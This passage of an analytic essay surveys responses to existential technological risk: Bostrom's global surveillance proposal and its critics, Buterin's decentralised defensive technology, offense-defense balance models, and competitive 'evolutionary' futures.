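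Pollution usually does not require policing because its damage builds up slowly. Authorities can punish polluters afterwards, and it does not matter if a few escape. To prevent a nuclear first strike, a global authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, and either send inspectors or keep its own arsenal in case a state cheated. To stop a pathogen that could kill billions, the world would need both policing and governance, since one state that refused to watch its citizens would endanger everybody.

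### The freedom tag

Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a system called the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device worn round the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. It continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, an officer watches the feed and may question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and both software and people monitor the officers for abuse.

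Bostrom calculates that the world could monitor everybody for less than 1% of its GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, or about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. This figure is a threshold for affordability, not an estimate of the actual cost. Bostrom thinks the system would plausibly pay for itself at this price by reducing ordinary crime.

A worldwide surveillance system would be harder to make reliable than to pay for. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction whatever the punishment, which means at least 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose each makes one attempt. If every successful attempt destroyed a city, 80 cities would be destroyed even if the system stopped 99% of attempts. If a single success would kill billions, the system could miss no more than about one attempt in 76,000 to have a 90%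 chance of stopping all 8,000. Each new generation would bring another 8,000 attempts, so with the same 90% chance each time, the system would have only a 35% chance of stopping every attempt over ten generations.

Surveillance could therefore work well until there is a lasting defence, such as a way to make everybody immune. If no such defence were possible, surveillance would have to keep becoming more reliable for ever, because a constant failure rate makes eventual catastrophe certain.

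A worldwide surveillance system might also have to exist before anyone knew it was needed. If a blogger explained how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon, governments would have hours or days to respond, but the system would take years to build. They could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", available to anyone who gained control of it, but replies that a careful system begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

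### How a single decision-maker could let invention continue

A global authority strong enough to do all this would probably be a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. Bostrom (2005) stresses in *What is a Singleton?* that it could take many forms, including a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine and a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. It could contain many groups with different aims and do nothing except guarantee security.

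Rivalry discourages caution. If the Manhattan Project's physicists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to check it, they would presumably have wanted to wait. But they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. A singleton would have no such rival. It could spend the ten years on the calculation, then forbid the test if the danger was real and proceed if it was not.

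A singleton could use the same power to hold back a new kind of gene-editing tool until a vaccine was ready. Bostrom thinks policing and governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities and make it safe to keep developing technology even in a vulnerable world. In principle, a singleton could therefore offer both safety and growth, which a general ban on invention could not.

Hidden side effects are the exception, because even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead without knowing about them. A singleton could do more research beforehand, but its scientists might all make the same mistake.

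### What screening would cost

How much screening slows growth depends on whether people can build on an invention while the screeners examine it. If they can, a one-year delay sets technology back by about a year in total. If they have to wait, the delays add up. Suppose each generation of technology takes five years and needs the one before, and screening adds a year. Growth that would have been 2% a year falls to about 1.7%, and after a century technology has improved about fivefold instead of sevenfold.

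Slower progress also carries a risk. In this example civilisation spends 20% longer at each level of technology, including the dangerous ones. On Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest argument, that would add 20% to its state risk, so screening would reduce that risk overall only if it lowered the hazard by more than a sixth.

Screeners would also refuse some harmless inventions. They would have a strong incentive to refuse too many, since people would blame them for a disaster but would not miss a medicine that never appeared. A state that makes this mistake today can see from its neighbours what it is missing. Bostrom lists several such outside corrections: other states may overtake a stagnant one, its people may leave, and foreign ideas may filter in. A singleton would have none of these, so excessive caution could lead to a permanent plateau.

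Surveillance could also reduce the supply of new ideas. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of surveillance, argues that political liberty promotes technological progress. Bostrom expects that people who think everything they do is on record might become "more guarded and blandly conventional", which would be a serious handicap in research.

There would also be some gains. Governments would no longer need to spend heavily on preparing for war with one another. Bostrom estimates that the nuclear arms race alone cost well over $10 trillion in today's money. Less crime and more trust might encourage trade. Nobody has measured whether these gains would exceed the losses, and the answer would depend on how much the screeners examined. Checking orders for synthetic DNA would hardly slow the economy, while checking every scientific paper might slow it a great deal.

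Bostrom notes that a government of Earth would stop being a singleton if independent space colonies existed within reach. It would have to keep control of the settlers, forbid them to leave, or let them go and lose its guarantee of safety.

### Whether it would survive later inventions

A surveillance system that screens new technology has to keep working once the technologies it allows are in use. Bostrom expects wider use of cryptography to make a centralised singleton harder to form, though officers watching through neck cameras could still read a message as somebody typed it. A cheap device that feeds the cameras convincing false video could be more troublesome, as could a new weapon whose production looks like ordinary work.

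The screeners could respond by extending their bans from weapons to anything that weakened their surveillance, including technologies with no destructive use, such as tools for private communication. This would keep the arrangement stable but give up more and more of the growth it was supposed to permit.

Technology could also change what rulers want or can get away with. Rulers today depend on soldiers, police and workers who may refuse to obey. Bostrom considers rulers who have an AI police force and robot workers, and so could kill much of their population without facing a revolt or ruining the economy. He thinks such rulers would often have less reason to do so, since they would already be secure and rich. But their subjects would depend on their good will, and a central surveillance system gives people much more to gain by seizing power.

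### How likely permanent tyranny is

Ord classes an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". According to a reference entry on dystopia, he distinguishes dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. In an enforced dystopia, a few people impose their will on the rest, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a desired dystopia, most people approve of a world that has lost nearly everything of value. In an undesired dystopia, nobody approves but nobody can stop it. The writer Scott Alexander imagines a society of this last kind, where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone obeys despite hating the system. Surveillance could sustain any of the three kinds, and perfect policing would make rules like those in Alexander's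 example harder to escape.

The economist Bryan Caplan considers enforced stability in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Nazi rule lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet and Chinese regimes became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. In extracts posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether these outcomes were inevitable or lucky. He argues that a regime lasts only if each leader's successor still believes in it. A totalitarian state with free neighbours will fall behind unless it lets its future leaders learn from them, but what those leaders learn may destroy their faith in the regime. A world government would have no neighbours, so it would not face this problem. Caplan therefore sees movement towards world government as the main political danger, and any technology that solves the succession problem as the main technological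 one.

Caplan gives a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand, in a passage quoted on Econlib (2008). Stephen Clare (2024), in a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%. Spread evenly over a thousand years, Caplan's 5% comes to about 0.5% per century, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

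Neither figure is enough to decide whether to build a world government, because both cover all the ways the future might go, including those in which nobody builds one. Clare gives a would-be eternal dictator only a 5% chance of success, partly because the rest of the world would resist. That chance would presumably be higher under a world government, since no outside countries would be left to resist. Clare also points out that technology may help resistance movements, and calls the trade-off with other global risks unresolved.

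The case for surveillance depends heavily on whether the definition of devastation includes disasters from which civilisation would recover. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world is vulnerable and would be devastated without surveillance, and that surveillance would prevent nine in ten of these disasters. If every such disaster were permanent, surveillance would lower existential risk by 18 percentage points, and a 2-point increase in the chance of permanent tyranny would be worth accepting. If civilisation would recover from nine in ten of them, the reduction would be only 1.8 points, and the same increase in the chance of tyranny would outweigh it. Bostrom's hypothesis could therefore be true without justifying surveillance to someone who cares mainly about existential risk.

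Caplan doubts that the other dangers are large enough to justify the remedy. Of the threats in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, only nuclear war makes him hesitate, and he fears that "overblown doomsday worries" will become the excuse for world government. He and Bostrom disagree mainly about how likely a black ball is. According to a review of the book, Caplan's chapter also claims that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously. If so, a world government that turned totalitarian would also be worse at protecting people from dangers nobody had noticed.

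Some people doubt that such a regime could last. One contributor to the online discussion *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* asks why a powerful elite would keep docile subjects for millennia when it could automate whatever it wanted done. The question is fair for rational rulers, but a regime might persist without a good reason. For example, an AI might go on carrying out a dead dictator's wishes.

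### A licence for global power

In *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?* (2023), Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry, who study existential risk and international relations, object to the way such proposals use the idea of security. They draw on securitisation theory, which holds that leaders who persuade people that something they value faces an existential threat can justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Governments have long done this in the name of the nation, and Hobson and Corry ask what happens when somebody does it in the name of humanity.

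Hobson and Corry worry first about who speaks for humanity. Colonial powers justified violence in the name of civilisation and did not count everybody as fully human. The world is still divided into unequal states, so those who already have power will probably define humanity's interest. Hobson and Corry fear "a global security elite" that would work within the existing international hierarchy and present its own interests as everybody's.

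Hobson and Corry also think that security measures lose a limit when they target risks instead of threats. A threat is direct and near, like an army at the border, and emergency measures can end when it withdraws. A risk is a possibility of future harm, and almost anything might contribute to one. Someone who wants to secure humanity against the possibility of a catastrophe therefore has reason to watch everyone all the time. They regard the vulnerable world hypothesis as the most dramatic example so far of where this reasoning can lead.

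Bostrom did not recommend the Panopticon, as a reader of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out in a reply to the essay. The reader notes that Bostrom discusses the dangers of surveillance and world government and would agree that they are enormous. But one passage in Bostrom's paper supports Hobson and Corry. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be satisfactory in theory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose stability on everyone else in an emergency. Hobson and Corry fear exactly this arrangement, though it could prevent a devastating war.

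Their argument gives a reason to ask who controls any global authority, what would count as the end of an emergency, and whether weaker countries could refuse. It does not show that the danger of an engineered pandemic is unreal, and they do not propose another way to prevent one.

### Narrow, federal and partial versions

Defenders of global governance can reply that a world authority would need only limited powers. Bostrom's argument supports only letting it suppress acts that an overwhelming majority strongly condemns and settle disputes between states that could otherwise devastate civilisation. The argument gives no reason for it to set taxes, run schools or decide what people may say.

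A camera that can detect bomb-making can also detect a political meeting. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must consent before the system operates, and each official sees only the information needed for a decision. This would make abuse harder as long as the bodies stayed independent, but a regime that captured all of them would control the whole system.

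Commenters on Caplan's 2005 post disagreed about whether a constitution could restrain a world government. James argued that governments readily ignore their constitutions today and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. Herb Kahler replied that a constitution with balanced powers would at least hamper a despot, who would also lack the foreign enemy that dictators use to justify emergency powers. The law professor Ilya Somin shares James's concern in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017). People can now escape bad policies by moving to another country, he argues, but nobody could leave a world state. A world federation whose members had different laws would preserve some of this choice, though not over the rules that applied everywhere.

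Governance may not require a world state. Nathan Sears's (2020) proposal for "existential security", to which Hobson and Corry were responding, keeps nation states and global institutions as the main actors and relies partly on mutual restraint. *The Time of Perils* (2025), a paper from the Institute for Futures Studies, argues that several leading theories of international relations predict a "world system of governance", meaning institutions and norms that settle disputes and reduce military competition. According to the paper, such a system would considerably lower the risk of extinction. It would be less dangerous than a singleton if states kept the power to resist, but that power would also let a state break an agreement when it mattered most.

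The most modest version covers one technology at a time. Countries have successfully cooperated to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals. For biology, Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in certain laboratories, better tracking of materials, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody needs a synthesis machine at home. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Rhys Lewis-Jones applies existential security to nuclear weapons alone.

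These measures would slow growth only a little and give nobody control of the world. But they would fail against a black ball from a field nobody was watching, or one people could make from ordinary materials. Each new dangerous technology would need its own agreement, and Bostrom warns that states may take longer to negotiate than they have between noticing a danger and needing to control it.

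## Defensive technology with power widely spread

The case for a central authority depends on attack being easier than defence. If technology that anybody could own made defence easier than attack, most attacks would fail, and nobody would need to watch everyone to stop attackers beforehand.

### From differential development to d/acc

The proposal grew out of the idea of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen gives the example of long-range nuclear missiles. They would threaten the world much less if countries had developed an effective missile shield before deploying them in large numbers.

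Bostrom's principle doesn't settle who should slow some technologies and speed up others. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants as little as possible to depend on a central authority. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he calls this philosophy "d/acc". The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin distrusts plans that give a small group extreme power in the hope that it will use that power wisely.

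Buterin also thinks that easy defence makes freedom easier to keep. Switzerland leaves much of its power to its cantons and decides major questions by referendum, and he thinks it has survived partly because mountains make it hard to invade. Defensive technology could give everyone similar protection. If people can make vaccines quickly, governments have less reason to punish those who spread a disease, and if computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. The Swiss example gives this some support, but Afghanistan is mountainous too, so being hard to conquer is not enough to keep a country free.

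In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin defends combining defence, decentralisation and acceleration by considering what happens when each is missing. Without defence, a decentralised world faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody offering protection and then ruling permanently. Without decentralisation, the central authority may be the source of danger. Buterin points out that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid pandemic. Without acceleration, whoever secretly keeps developing technology will get ahead of everyone who stopped.

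### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defence into physical and digital kinds. Physical defence works either on a large scale, against war and disaster, or on a microscopic scale, against disease. He divides digital defence by whether people can easily agree on who the attacker is. They usually can when someone breaks into a computer, but often cannot when someone spreads a disputed claim.

| Kind | Example of a defence | What related technology could do in peaceful times |
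|---|---|---|
| Physical | Solar panels and batteries that keep working when supply chains fail | Provide cheap, clean energy |
| Biological | Air filters, early detection and quick vaccines | Treat chronic diseases and perhaps slow ageing |
| Cyber | Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves as intended | Let researchers use private data without exposing it |
| Information | Community Notes, with which users of the social network X add corrections to posts | Help large groups find points of agreement |

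Buterin considers resilient infrastructure the most underrated physical defence, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than explosions and radiation.

For biological defence, he imagines a pandemic in 2042 that might have been five times worse than Covid. Buildings filter their air, pocket testers detect the virus, and the outbreak ends within two months, although only about 60% of people take further precautions. Whether these defences would work depends on how contagious the disease is. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others, filters halve transmission, and the careful 60% neither catch nor spread the disease. Each case then leads to 3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.6, new ones, and the outbreak shrinks. If each infected person would otherwise infect ten others, each case leads to two new ones, and the outbreak grows.

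It is often hard to say which technologies are defensive. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) observes that many nuclear powers describe their weapons as defensive, and that a country could kill people by withholding a vaccine. He adds that what is considered misinformation today can later become conventional wisdom. Buterin accepts that some cases will be unclear but doesn't think they undermine the principle, just as disputes about the meaning of freedom don't make freedom worthless.

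### Why knowledge cannot be purely defensive

Nielsen doubts that people can sort technologies into safe and dangerous ones. In *Which Future?* (2026), he argues that any deep enough understanding of the world is useful for both good and ill. Quantum mechanics helped people develop semiconductors and modern molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. Researchers who learn to make a virus safe enough to deliver a gene therapy also learn something about what makes viruses dangerous. Differential development is therefore easier to apply to finished products, such as an air filter or a bomb, than to basic science.

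For the same reason, Nielsen doubts that developers can make a powerful AI system safe just by controlling what it will do. Someone else can remove the restrictions or build a similar system without them. He compares this to trying to make matches that cannot start a harmful fire.

People have dealt with fire mainly by making their surroundings safer, with materials that burn less easily, building codes, and alarms. Nielsen reports that as of 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, almost 2% of its GDP. The figure comes from a study of the total cost of fire, so it probably includes damage as well as protection. By that figure, a rich country already spends a larger share of GDP on protection against a single danger than the 1% Bostrom set as the threshold for affordable worldwide surveillance. Fire codes are expensive and many people dislike them,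 but they protect a building's occupants no matter who starts the fire.

Similar protection against disease would mean making ordinary buildings safer. Nielsen repeats an observation, which he believes came from the researcher Carl Shulman, that high-security laboratory space costs within a small multiple of San Francisco property, both very roughly $1,000 per square foot. People in a rich city could therefore probably afford a great deal of protection if biological disasters became common, though most of the world is much poorer than San Francisco.

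The world's vulnerability depends on what people have built and how they govern themselves, as well as on what nature allows. A pathogen that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune. Nielsen treats vulnerability as a matter of degree that changes over time. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable part of the world's resources. By 2026, he thinks, bioengineering had put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups at much lower cost.

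### Safety that markets don't supply

Nielsen thinks markets supply safety well when customers can see the danger and suffer from it quickly. Airlines lose business when their aircraft crash, and deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in 50 years. Markets do much worse when harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with air pollution.

The history of refrigerators shows both sides. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs. The switch made refrigerators safer for customers, but CFCs damaged the ozone layer, and scientists took decades to understand the damage. Governments eventually agreed to replace CFCs, partly because DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and stood to profit from the change.

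Protection against existential risk benefits everyone, including people who pay nothing for it, which is a problem for a movement that wants safety without central direction. Nielsen complains that Buterin's first essay left open how to make safety more profitable. The makers of the Covid vaccines, for example, captured almost none of the value they created, and Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

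In 2025 Buterin offered two answers. One was new ways of paying for public goods, including a system in which juries compare the value of related projects and AI models extend their judgements to thousands more. The other was to make the owners of equipment partly liable if an AI broke into it and used it to cause a catastrophe, which would give every owner a reason to make it secure. Liability may be impossible to enforce after a real catastrophe, though, because the people involved could all be dead.

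A tax on dangerous AI could work before any harm occurs, but Nielsen doubts that anyone could set the right rate. Recent American administrations have estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at anywhere from less than $10 to more than $200, and people understand that harm far better than the danger of a new technology.

### When more investment favours defence

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that the balance between attack and defence often changes with the amount each side invests. In their models of invasions and cyberattacks, greater investment by both sides first helps the attacker and then the defender. Writers on war often describe the balance as a fixed ratio instead. On that view, if an attacker has to spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million, it should take $6 million to defeat one who spends $2 million.

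Suppose a border has ten places where an army could attack, each with room for one attacking division, and the attacker loses two soldiers for each defender it meets. If both sides have one division, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it has to put a tenth of a division at each place. The attacker sends everything to one place, loses a fifth of its force and breaks through with 0.8 of a division. With three divisions on each side, 1.2 divisions break through. With five, the defender has half a division at each place and nothing gets through.

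France's Maginot Line may be an example of how greater resources on both sides can favour the defender. In 1940 German forces went around these fortifications, which France had not extended along the Belgian border partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both France and Germany had had twice the resources.

For cyberattacks, they count "zero days", meaning flaws in a program that an attacker knows about and the defenders do not. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defenders find and fix D, each at random. The expected number of zero days is

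zero days = A × (N − D) / N

The table applies this formula to a program with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the defenders find | Zero days if the attacker finds as many | Zero days if the attacker finds twice as many, up to all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a few of the flaws, they mostly find different ones, so better tools help the attackers. Once defenders have found nearly all of them, even attackers with much greater resources have little left to exploit. If AI makes flaws much easier for everyone to find, the world could become less safe at first and much safer later.

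Defence wins in the end only if full protection at any one point defeats an attack there, the defender can fully protect every point, and the attacker has to break through somewhere to succeed. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and would get in one another's way if a ship launched enough of them to cover every approach. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its target and the ship fires two at each incoming missile, a quarter of the missiles get through on average. That is 2.5 out of 10 or 25 out of 100, so the danger grows when both sides double their efforts.

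Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for later research, but the same conditions suggest which biological defences are most promising. A vaccine usually protects against one disease or a few related ones, and nobody could prepare vaccines for every possible pathogen. Air filters work against many airborne diseases, including unknown ones, so a country could plausibly protect most of its indoor spaces from them, though not from diseases that spread in other ways.

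The theory is also less reassuring about existential risk than about ordinary crime. If the defenders and the attacker each find 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker can still expect about one zero day. That may be an acceptable risk for a bank, but if a single successful attack could end civilisation, the defenders would have to find all 100.

### Whether defence is keeping pace

The cyberattack model assumes that no new flaws appear while the two sides search. But programmers add new ones all the time, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would win decisively only if defenders found most flaws faster than new ones appeared. By 2025 Buterin thought that formal verification, secure hardware and sandboxing, which confines a program so that it cannot damage the rest of a computer, had improved enough to make much better security possible.

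*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives a reason for caution. In its model, the attacker's AI both strengthens attacks and erodes defences, and this erosion grows from zero as the defender invests more in AI. An additional unit of defensive AI may therefore do more good at first than an additional unit of offensive AI does harm, but the defender can lose this advantage by investing more. Garfinkel and Dafoe instead expect high levels of investment to favour the defender. The disagreement depends on whether AI mainly helps defenders close a limited number of gaps or becomes another target that attackers can weaken.

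Finding a flaw is also useless unless somebody repairs it. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats discovery and repair as separate investments, and finds that the defender should deter attacks completely if either is cheap enough compared with the damage an attack would do, and otherwise accept some risk. In this model, the highest price worth paying for deterrence is proportional to the damage, so a company that would suffer only a tenth of the total harm from an attack would stop paying at a tenth of the price worth paying for society as a whole.

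Favourable theories also assume that defenders will invest in protection. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses this point about organisations with weak security. The largest technology companies are willing to pay for the best defences, and their customers get some of the benefit. But many of those customers also run their own software, which they have to protect themselves. The average level of protection can therefore rise while a hospital or water company stays exposed.

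These differences make it hard to say which side is winning overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean different things, including how likely, damaging or difficult attacks are. It concludes that a single measure is probably neither possible nor desirable, and that people should try to shift the balance towards defence wherever it stands now.

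The outlook is worse in biology. Evo 2, an AI model released in 2025, was trained on the genomes of a vast range of organisms. Its developers left out viruses that infect humans and other complex life so that the model would perform poorly on them, and it did very poorly. But they also released the model for anyone to modify, and they acknowledged that further training might undo the precaution. Nielsen is almost certain that it would.

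Protection against misuse was still patchy when Nielsen surveyed it in 2024. Companies that made about 80% of the world's synthetic DNA had voluntarily agreed to check their customers and orders, but he considered their standards weak. By January 2025, Buterin saw progress on open-source vaccines and growing recognition that indoor air matters. These are useful beginnings, but they won't protect a country until the vaccines are ready and buildings have been improved.

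Even defenders with better AI might not keep up with attackers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that a very capable protein-prediction system may be unable to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. If AI in some field approaches the best possible performance, defenders can no longer rely on having a better system than attackers, and the outcome depends on whether attack or defence is inherently easier.

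Defensive research can create dangers of its own. After anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI concluded that the sender was a biodefence researcher who worked for the US army. This supports Buterin's fear that the danger may come from a trusted centre. But his decentralised approach has risks too. He wants defensive tools to be open for anyone to inspect, which means attackers can read them as well. Garfinkel and Dafoe say the evidence is inconclusive on whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers or defenders more.

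### When one technology has no defence

Nielsen's main objection to d/acc concerns "recipes for ruin", his term for simple, cheap instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage. Some might be harmless once people had prepared for them, but others might be almost impossible to defend against, whatever else people had invented. Nielsen thinks d/acc is very sensible if no recipe of the second kind exists, but only a good start if one does. In that case, the only sensible protection would be never to discover it.

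A long series of technological transitions gives people many chances to find a weapon that defence can't stop. Suppose defence eventually succeeds against every new weapon except one, which carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year. Civilisation would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years, however good its other defences were. To prevent this, somebody would need the power to stop research everywhere, and d/acc tries to avoid creating such an authority.

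Even when a defence is possible, it takes time to build. Nielsen points out that protection often requires the whole of society to cooperate, so it arrives only as fast as institutions can act, however fast invention moves. Suppose each dangerous technology has a 1% chance per year of destroying civilisation until society has protected itself, which takes five years. If such a technology appears every 20 years, civilisation has a 78% chance of surviving a century. If AI speeds up invention tenfold but protection still takes five years, the chance falls to 8%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest argument, that faster progress shortens exposure to each danger, does not apply here because the exposure lasts until slow institutions have put the protection in place.

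Supporters of d/acc can reply that good defences build on one another. Clean indoor air protects against this year's airborne diseases and next century's, and secure computers would make many kinds of attack harder, including attacks by AI. Each new danger might therefore take less time to protect against than the one before. If the first gap lasts five years and each later one is a tenth shorter, the cumulative risk from all future technologies adds up to 0.5, which leaves a 61% chance of surviving them all. If each gap is half as long as the last, the chance is 90%. Nobody knows whether the gaps will shrink, and the argument doesn't apply to a weapon with no defence.

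These defences are also useful if the worst fears turn out to be wrong. Air filters would still reduce ordinary illness, whereas a worldwide surveillance system built for a danger that never came would only tempt a future tyrant. People can start building defences now without agreeing on how vulnerable the world is. A government or company that turned bad also could not seize them all at once.

But a partial shift towards defence might make relations between countries worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with few weapons. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they have to arm heavily and any war is large. When attack has a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be shorter and smaller.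 A world where attack starts far ahead could therefore go through its worst period as it shifts towards defence. This result concerns states that fight for gain, so it is no reason to worry less about a group that wants to kill everyone.

### How much central control remains

Buterin found one criticism of his first essay especially compelling. People worried about AI told him that there would be time to build all these defences if strong AI were 50 years away, but that it might be only about three years away, with superintelligence three years later. In that case, speeding up protective technology would not be enough, and somebody would also have to slow down AI.

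He would rely on liability first. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. One method would be to build industrial AI chips that stopped working unless three major international bodies all approved their use every week. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. They would have to approve all the chips or none, so they could not favour one country or exempt its army.

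This power is narrower than that of Bostrom's global authority, since it would leave ordinary computers alone and wouldn't require watching citizens. Still, any one of the three bodies could stop most advanced AI in the world. Buterin calls such measures temporary, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. The measures would be worthwhile only if people used the time to build lasting defences.

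Nielsen also thinks decentralised safety needs some surveillance, which has helped to prevent fires, plane crashes and the spread of nuclear weapons. He wants it designed to limit the power of those who watch. For example, a central screening service could check DNA orders in encrypted form, so that only the company making the DNA would learn what a customer had ordered. The company could keep an encrypted record, which investigators could open with something like a search warrant if a new disease appeared. A group called SecureDNA has built a prototype using some of these ideas. Nielsen doesn't think anyone yet knows how to make surveillance in general both effective and safe from abuse.

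### What could grow and what would slow down

This approach permits more growth than most others, because Buterin thinks delay does great harm. People would go on inventing, trading and getting richer, and much of the technology that protected them would also improve their lives. Buterin counts self-sufficient settlements on other planets as defence, since some people would survive a disaster on Earth. However, defence may not remain easier than attack between star systems.

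Protection would cost money, but probably not enough to stop growth. If protecting against five major dangers cost 2% of GDP each, about what fire cost the United States, people would have 10% less to spend on other things. With growth of 2% a year, that would set them back about five years. The cost would matter more if every new technology permanently added to it.

The main slowdown would be in AI that acts on its own. Buterin would build AI as a tool that people direct, then connect it more closely to human minds, perhaps through brain implants, until superintelligence combined people and machines. Nielsen isn't sure this would make the world safer, since more capable people could also discover recipes for ruin. Buterin is also wary of enthusiasm for military technology, because a government that is responsible today may not stay that way.

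Nielsen would go further and keep people away from lines of research that lead to weapons nobody can defend against. He thinks humanity has some choice about what to explore, because it isn't bound to invent everything that is possible. But it is hard to know where research will lead. The discoveries physicists made between 1901 and 1932 looked beneficial at the time, and they contained the ideas behind nuclear weapons. A government that restricted only obvious dangers would probably miss the next such surprise, and to rule it out, it would have to restrict a great deal of harmless science.

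## A lasting balance among competing powers

Buterin's decentralised world would contain many independent states and companies, and probably AI systems acting for them. Even if none could conquer the others, they might push one another into choices that nobody wanted. For example, a government might give AI control of its army because its rivals had already done so. A lasting balance among such powers would have to keep the peace and also leave them free to spend some of their resources on what makes life good.

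### Futures that nobody chooses

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. A compromise that left everyone slightly dissatisfied would still count as chosen, as would a market that a government deliberately set up.

The spread of farming is Assadi's main historical example. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not a mistake, because nobody made the decision.

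Competition seems weaker today. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks they could gain an economic advantage by relaxing the rules. Assadi gives two reasons why competition may intensify again if growth slows. People can now afford to spend on things that do not help them compete, but if wealth eventually stops growing while population keeps rising, they may again have to struggle to survive. Technology also changes too fast for any one set of institutions to displace the rest, but if invention slowed, there would be time for that to happen.

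Growth therefore protects people from competition as long as it continues. Bostrom expects civilisation to become safer at technological maturity, when few dangerous discoveries remain. If Assadi is right, technological maturity is also when the most competitive way of life could spread everywhere and stay.

Competition could also change what the competitors want. Assadi considers digital minds that can copy and modify themselves. Those that worked harder or feared failure more might win more work and make more copies, and they might lose any trait that didn't help, as whales lost their feet. In an extreme case, which Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might even lose consciousness. If somebody later stopped the competition, it might already have changed the minds left to choose the future.

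### Three conditions that would prevent it

A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but do long-term harm. Independent powers could also ban them by agreement, if they coordinated strongly enough. If defence were much easier than attack, each power could ignore its rivals. For example, some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because, for most of history, no farmers could reach them by sea.

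Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of these conditions. If it couldn't, the probability of such a future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

Assadi does not propose values for these probabilities. The table shows what some possible values would imply.

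| Chance of a world government | Chance of strong coordination without one | Chance of strong defence without either | Minimum chance of an evolutionary future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 40% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 99% | 0.8% |

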